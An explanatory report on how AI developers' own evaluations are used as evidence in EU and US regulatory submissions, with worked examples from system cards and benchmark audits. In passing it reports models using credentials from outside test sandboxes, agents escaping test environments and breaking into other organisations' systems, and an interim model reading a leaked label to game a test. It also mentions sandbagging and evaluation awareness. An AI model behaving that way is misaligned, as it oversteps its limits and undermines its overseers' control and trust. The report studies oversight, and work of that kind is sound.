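# Developer-run evaluations as evidence in AI regulatory submissions

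## What is a developer-run evaluation, and how does it reach a regulator?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does once safeguards are in place. In a developer-run evaluation, the company that built the model designs the test, runs it and reports the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, publish theirs at each major release in a system card, a public document describing a model's tests and safeguards. Companies that build large models test them before release and also report the results to public authorities such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The authority then has to decide how much to trust tests that a company ran on its own product.

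The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning in the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study, drew on interviews with 16 experts. Some used the word only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of the model's effects on users and society once it is in use. Developers' public reporting mostly covered the first kind.

Tests of the model itself commonly measure capability, propensity or safeguards. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 included an example of each, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To test capability, Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities the model could find again (89.6%). To test propensity, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox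 (a sealed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weak, a low rate suggests restraint more than inability, provided the model does not behave better when it recognises a test (a problem known as evaluation awareness). For safeguards, the example is Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model sold with stricter filters. Anthropic reported that these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1 and were just as robust.

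A regulator needs to know which of these a figure describes. A model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the knowledge to build one, and a good filter on the public version does not protect against someone who has stolen the underlying model. Measured capability also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that elicitation generally aims at what moderate effort can reach, which is less than everything the model could do under any conditions.

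An outside evaluator is a person or body outside the company that built a model who tests or reviews it. Outside evaluators differ in whom they answer to. A contractor paid by the developer works to the developer's brief and reports mainly to the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that some clients want a hostile stress test, while others want results that look like compliance. Where a government appoints the evaluator or does the testing itself, the government chooses the tests. Academics and journalists sometimes test without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* dates the first such partnership, between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, to mid-September 2026.

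A single published judgement can draw on both in-house evaluations and input from outside evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators' input contributed to the risk determinations, which Anthropic made itself.

### From a named risk to a published result

One result in that card concerned the danger that someone might use the model to run a covert influence campaign. It went through a long series of decisions before anyone outside the developer could read it.

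A developer begins by identifying the risks to evaluate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out this process for companies that sign it, which is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must consider a short list of specified risks, search for others, and then write scenarios of how each risk could cause harm. They decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. Different scenarios for the same risk can call for different tests, as with an influence operation that floods social media and one that targets a few officials in private.

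Next, the developer picks tasks to stand in for the scenario. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5, the company's test scores how effectively a model can plan and run a simulated covert operation. The targets are also simulated, which makes the test easy to repeat and avoids manipulating real people. However, this somewhat reduces construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

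The developer must also decide which model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Here it tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, the sensible choice for a capability test because refusals could hide an ability. Testing Fable 5.1 would have shown what ordinary customers get.

The model then goes into a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what a plausible attacker could manage. Developers must still choose many settings, such as how much computing power the model may spend on an answer, which tools it has, whether it gets extra training, and how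 the prompts are worded. The number of attempts can greatly change a score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Its score on a single attempt is 20%. If the developer counts the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, a convention called pass@5, the score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both scores are correct, but a reader who does not know which convention applies can misjudge how capable the model is.

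Scoring requires more judgement, especially where no answer key exists. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked on biology problems with Mythos 5.2 and graders rated their reports. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. The feasibility scores are more reassuring than the other results, so somebody at the developer has to decide which measure counts for more.

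The score means little until the developer compares it with a threshold, and developers write their own thresholds. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to describe and justify their risk tiers and their criteria for accepting a risk, but do not supply the tiers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template with sample wording that developers may customise. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help, and OpenAI decides how many counts as "many". In August 2026 the company reported that it could not rule out that level for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. By 3 September, it had concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, and it strengthened its protections. The threshold in the biology case is less clear. thezvi agreed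 with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it.

On the influence test, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2 of its own harmful-manipulation scale. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the targets were simulated rather than human and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores had bunched too close to the top to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

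Both reasons are fair, but Anthropic knew about the simulated targets before it ran the test, and they would have been just as artificial had the score come out low. There may be a good case for treating a low score as more conclusive than a high one. If simulated targets are easier to sway than people, a model's failure to sway them is reassuring, but its success is only weak evidence that it could sway people. That argument depends on how gullible the simulated targets are, and a regulator would be right to ask for evidence of this.

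Finally, the developer writes the summary. In a card of more than 200 pages, the influence result gets one sentence in the executive summary and a short section later on. A card may also change after release. OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A filing that cites a system card should therefore give the date of the version used.

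### Two kinds of submission, four kinds of decision

A regulatory submission is anything a developer gives an authority to inform a decision. Some are filings required by a law or by a code made under it. For example, signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office a Model Report, which covers a model's risks and tests. Anthropic keeps one compliance framework for both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the same programme of testing serves two jurisdictions. Other submissions are responses to consultations, in which an authority asks for views before it settles a policy. A filing has prescribed headings and an omission can be a breach, whereas a company chooses which evidence to include in a consultation response.

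Test results in these documents can affect whether a duty applies. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A claim that a new model is as safe as an older one will normally rely on evaluations, so a developer's own tests may help exempt its model from independent assessment.

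The authority can also use results to help judge whether the developer has met a duty. It then looks at the quality of the testing as well as the score. Samwald and colleagues state explicitly that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A third use is to help the authority decide whether to open an investigation, demand a fix, delay a release or intervene in some other way, where the law allows it.

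The last decision is whether to make a rule at all, and consultation responses matter most here. In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, through the federal standards agency NIST or through access for researchers. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing.

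An authority needs stronger evidence for some of these decisions than for others. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged in 2024 that evaluations were most usable for exploring which risks deserve attention, less usable for investigating a particular company, and least usable as a condition for letting a model onto the market. The influence result for Mythos 5.1 shows why that ordering makes sense. It is too ambiguous to clear or condemn the model, but it is a good reason for an authority to find out more about AI-run influence campaigns.

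### Why developers test their own models

Developers have the fullest access to their models. They hold the trained model, its training data and the versions without safeguards, and they can examine the model's internal workings as it runs. Under the Code, signatories must arrange for outside evaluators to get some of this access, including to the model's internal activations and written-out reasoning. Developers also have more time to run tests. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with Astra before release. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

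The engineers who trained a model also know which prompts and tools get the best performance from it, while outside evaluators may need weeks to find this out. An outside test that uses poorly chosen prompts or tools can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The strongest argument for developer-run evaluation is probably timing. An outside evaluator usually gets a model when it is nearly finished, while the developer can test it during training. Samwald and colleagues build on this by asking signatories to run lighter tests at set points, for instance each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. If a test finds a worrying ability halfway through, the company can change course before anyone, including its own employees, relies on the model. Much of this testing is the ordinary engineering work of finding and fixing faults, and would continue even if there were no regulator.

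None of this shows that an authority can rely on the developer's tests alone. Outsiders have less access partly because the developer decides what they may see. Security is a better reason to keep some testing in-house. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, accepted in its comment to the NTIA that internal evaluation is necessary where a company cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In such cases, it said, the company should state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests, and what it would do if it found them. The software industry's trade group BSA argued in the same consultation that compulsory publication would make internal assessments less thorough, because companies would look less hard for problems. That may well be true, but a confidential filing to a regulator would address much of the concern.

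In *Independent Evaluations* (March 2024), the NTIA found that internal evaluations were at that time more mature and robust than independent ones, but unlikely to be sufficient. It reasoned that companies may assess themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would, and that other fields had found independent checks necessary. It recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluations. The finding on maturity deserves a little caution, because the comments the agency cited for it came from four business associations and a software company, Workday. It also describes the field in early 2024. By November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third outside body, Frontier Design, were all testing the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as Help Net Security reports.

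## What must developers file, and what can authorities check?

The most detailed filing duties are in the EU's AI Act. Article 53 requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability and sets the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers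 of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

Neither article specifies how to run a good evaluation. The Code of Practice does so for companies that choose to sign it, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have. A company that does not sign must show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means.

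### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so any check of the evidence is likely to happen while customers are using the model.

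In the report, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation used in the evaluations. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An expert reading the samples might notice, for example, that a model failed a task only because its tools broke. But if such a fault affects 5% of runs, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of five random samples will show it. The AI Office also has to trust that the developer chose the samples at random.

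The Code's standards for evaluations borrow from experimental science. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the set-up, and external validity, meaning the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Another team should also be able to reproduce it. Developers must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and give their testers enough time, computing power and access. Officials can't tell from the score alone how far a developer has met these standards, so they also need the descriptions of method in the Model Report.

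The Code also normally requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators. A developer can be exempt if it found nobody qualified, but it must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can also be exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already fully assessed. It must then show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and it must know of no difference in the model's design or behaviour likely to raise the risk.

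In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, calls outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act. But Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who should do it, and the Act's preamble accepts either internal or independent external testing. The Code clearly requires outside testers, with some exceptions. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and that argument isn't obviously wrong.

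Reports from different developers may also be hard to compare. Christoph warned in February 2026 that free-form Model Reports would leave each country's regulator to build its own template. He proposed a standard summary that would state the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. Developers could still use different tests, but omissions would be much easier to spot.

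### What the AI Office can verify

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue with the developer, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. If the AI Office needs more, it can use Article 91 to request the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with any additional information necessary to assess compliance. This could include the full set of outputs from a test, or earlier drafts of an analysis. The evidence is still the developer's own, but the AI Office chooses which parts to see.

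The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office may also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and the developer has to provide access to the model.

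The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees, and the developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which could otherwise let the developer see the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

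These powers allow the AI Office to repeat a developer's evaluation as well as design new ones. Besides the model, it would need the original tasks, harness and scoring rules to repeat an evaluation properly. The regulation's list of access rights does not name these, but the AI Office could probably request them under Article 91. If it used its own harness and got a different score, it would have to work out whether the cause was a mistake by the developer or a difference between the two tests.

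The AI Office's options after a bad evaluation result depend partly on who ran the evaluation. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that developers take steps to comply with Article 53, among other measures, or that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request that a developer reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A worrying score in a developer's Model Report is therefore not enough for that request, and the Commission would have to test the model itself or have its experts do so. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

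According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a developer that ignores a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fine applies only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it turns out to have relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

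A developer that truthfully reported a poor evaluation would not have made a false filing. The developer might still have breached Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art methods, but the AI Office could prove this only if it had enough expertise to describe a better evaluation.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining these powers, though accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but some requests must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on them for the news service MLex on 26 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies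 using new AI powers* (2026), but it did not name them.

The accounts also disagree on whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq describes them as legally binding. Part of the confusion may come from the Act's separate rules for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Mondaq explains that under those rules, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says that ignoring a request can also lead to a fine. In either case, a company that replied falsely would risk a fine. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had answered, so the question of whether they could stay silent did not come up in practice.

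Mondaq divides the requests into two groups and gives the figure of 30 companies for the group asked about copyright and training data. The other group received questions about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so the number of companies asked about evaluations may be much smaller than 30.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

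The companies had already filed incident reports, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This is a problem for any system of self-reporting, even when the companies are honest. A fine for an incomplete filing may encourage a developer to disclose what it knows, but it does less to reveal what the developer has not noticed.

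It is also uncertain how far the Act covers these incidents, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption is read broadly, developers could have to give the AI Office an evaluation of the finished model but very little information about what went wrong during testing.

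Bloomberg also reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Some of the Act's supporters worried that the AI Office would not be able to check what it received. Before a European Council meeting of the EU's national leaders, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market, as well as requests for information.

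The letter is right that the process starts with the developer's own account. The law already allows the AI Office to challenge that account, so the main doubt is whether it has the people and equipment to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that called the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write the letter, so its report is not independent support. However, Finland and Estonia similarly said in their own letter, described in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

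The Commission is preparing secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology outlet Heise. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, citing Politico, reports that the AI Office has hired independent researchers, including some from METR. The office can also call on the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

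### What American laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. As signed in September 2025, the law requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply without outside evaluators, as long as it discloses this.

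SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could be valuable because a developer may rely on a powerful model for months before selling it. But the law gives the state no power like the one in the EU Act's Article 92 to demand the model and test it.

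SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including where a developer fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. The law does not set a technical standard for evaluations comparable to the Code's. A developer with a modest framework could therefore comply by running modest tests and reporting them accurately. Outside researchers can still use the published reports to criticise the tests, although developers may redact the reports to protect trade secrets or security. Developers must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

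New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office might develop the expertise to ask better questions about a developer's evaluations, but the law still relies on what the developer discloses.

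Other state measures try to add outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Auditors can do useful work without repeating any evaluations, for example by comparing the published summary with the company's records. An audit would reveal much less about whether the tests were any good unless the auditors also had the skills and access to examine the model.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That would give developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report auditor misconduct. California's two-year session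 ended in August 2026, so anyone citing either bill in a submission should first check its final outcome. Anyone citing the Illinois measure should likewise check its final terms.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that OpenAI backed it in September 2026. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen and see results that the developer leaves out of its system card. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that this would not be enough to change companies' behaviour. She also wanted measurement standards, a way to tell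 affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems found. Disclosing failed checks is especially important for regulators, because an evaluator who can report only to the company does little to inform them.

In the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that the signatories did not clarify how they would carry out these measures. It also describes a letter from 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who argued that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for a body that would set containment standards and publish serious incidents. An accord can still influence what companies do, particularly if their customers or investors expect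 them to honour it. But a regulator can't treat a promised audit as evidence until it knows who did the audit and what they examined.

### Which authorities can rerun a test?

The table compares the three laws with the accord.

| Regime | Evaluation evidence owed, and to whom | Who may produce it | What the authority can check | Maximum penalty for a false or incomplete filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
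| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation on request; Model Report to the AI Office from Code signatories | The developer, with outside evaluators normally required under the Code | Documents, test records and the model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Published report for each new model; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer's published and filed accounts | $1 million per violation |
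| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework; incident reports to the state | The developer | The developer's published and filed accounts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No legally required filing | The developer, with a promised external auditor | No legal power to check | None |

Only the EU regime gives an authority a clear legal right to obtain a developer's model and rerun the evaluation. California and New York can punish a false account, but their laws leave them to detect it from the developer's own documents or from other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report. The FRONTIER Act would give outside evaluators enough access to check the tests, but this would help an authority only if the evaluators could report to it. For now, the difference is smaller in practice than in law. The Commission said in December that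 it had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, so it too was still relying on what the developers told it.

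## What can a test result establish about a model?

A developer might truthfully report that its model gave dangerous help in none of 300 trials and conclude that the risk is low. An authority could rerun the test, get the same result and still have good reason to doubt that conclusion. It follows only if the tasks measured the dangerous ability, the scoring was correct, the testers brought out what the model can do, the sample was large enough and the trials resembled real use. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 59% (0.9⁵).

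### Measuring the right thing

A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to use a stand-in, such as exam questions about laboratory problems, just as Anthropic's influence test used simulated targets. The test has construct validity only to the extent that success on the stand-in correlates with success at the real task. The test is less valid if it leaves out something relevant, such as manual skill, or measures something irrelevant, such as whether the model follows the required answer format.

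*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and found that researchers often neglect this. The team, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down using a keyword search, a language model and finally human readers. Then 29 experts used a fixed list of questions to review the remaining papers, covering what each benchmark claimed to measure, how its creators chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

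Most of the papers in the review (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the review is a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

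The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, including many of the tests in system cards. Developers' tests could be better than the academic ones, because developers can pay for specialist question-writers and private data. But the academic benchmarks had at least passed peer review at a conference, and half of them were still published without any argument for their validity.

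OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of two tests that OpenAI retired, in which the model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to certain proteins. The scores came from another computer model's predictions of binding, so a high score might mean only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

In the other test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model did not know how many to look for. Astra scored 0.0%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra's zero was probably due more to how it handled the unknown number of binders than to its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label left in the test environment. Both tests had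 helped the company judge whether a model was dangerous enough for its highest biological risk level, and a regulator who saw only the zero could easily have been reassured by it.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a well-chosen task gives a misleading score if the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI coding, has 500 problems from real software projects, with automated checks that decide whether the model's fix works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarding the faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review by OpenAI, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

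Most of the flawed problems had checks that were too strict. One check accepted a fix only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. Other checks tested for features that the description did not specify.

The 59.4% applies to the hard problems OpenAI chose to audit, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn was about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The apparent slowdown in AI coding progress may have been partly due to the limits of the test.

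Another error made models look stronger than they were. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. They had evidently seen this material in training, which is known as contamination. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some of the marking had made models look weaker than they were, and it was impossible to tell from the score alone which effect was larger.

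OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, which could be too low because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

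Some of the checks in SWE-Bench Pro were too strict, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a separate reason to be careful when comparing OpenAI's scores with other companies'.

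backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a brief digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. If that is right, it matters for how regulators use scores. A faulty answer key penalises every model that answers correctly, so it can leave the ranking of models intact but may still change whether a model passes a fixed threshold. In a test for dangerous capabilities, marking right answers as wrong makes a model look safer than it is.

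OpenAI and Epoch deserve credit for disclosing errors in tests they had built or promoted. They could find many of these errors because many people had used the tests and studied the failures. A private test written for one system card gets much less scrutiny, although it is also less likely to have leaked into training data. Developers can also make mistakes when they run a test. When OpenAI updated Astra's system card on 22 September, it also corrected scores on a set of health evaluations that it had configured wrongly.

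### When the model refuses to answer

Some scoring choices, such as how to count refusals, have no single right answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The company uses 80%, the score of the expert consensus, as a threshold. Astra declined to answer many of the questions and scored 63.33%, well below the threshold. OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success, which raised the result to 90.00%.

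On 60 questions, these percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions when scoring its own tests. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put the model above the threshold here, but they won't always give the same result. With 30 correct answers, 20 refusals and 10 wrong answers, OpenAI's method would give 83% and SecureBio's 75%.

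OpenAI deliberately risks overstating what the model can do by assuming that Astra could have correctly answered every question it refused, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The likely downside is that the company restricts a model more than it needs to. If it counted refusals as failures, it might miss a dangerous ability masked by the refusals. OpenAI's preference seems right for a test of biological weapons knowledge.

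The choice also affected how strong the overall evidence looked. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra belonged at its "High" level for biology, meaning it could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. Astra passed three thresholds with the adjustment and two without it. OpenAI treated the model as High and described this as a precaution.

The adjustment is less suitable for tracking progress. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to the model refusing more often, and to a lesser extent to greater ability. Testing a version without refusals would be better, and OpenAI did this for several of the tests for its higher, "Critical" level. However, that version doesn't always score highest. On one protein test, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

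### Getting the most out of the model

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. Elicitation therefore matters much more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. OpenAI describes its capability results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists ways someone might elicit more capability from Astra, including further training, longer runs and a different harness.

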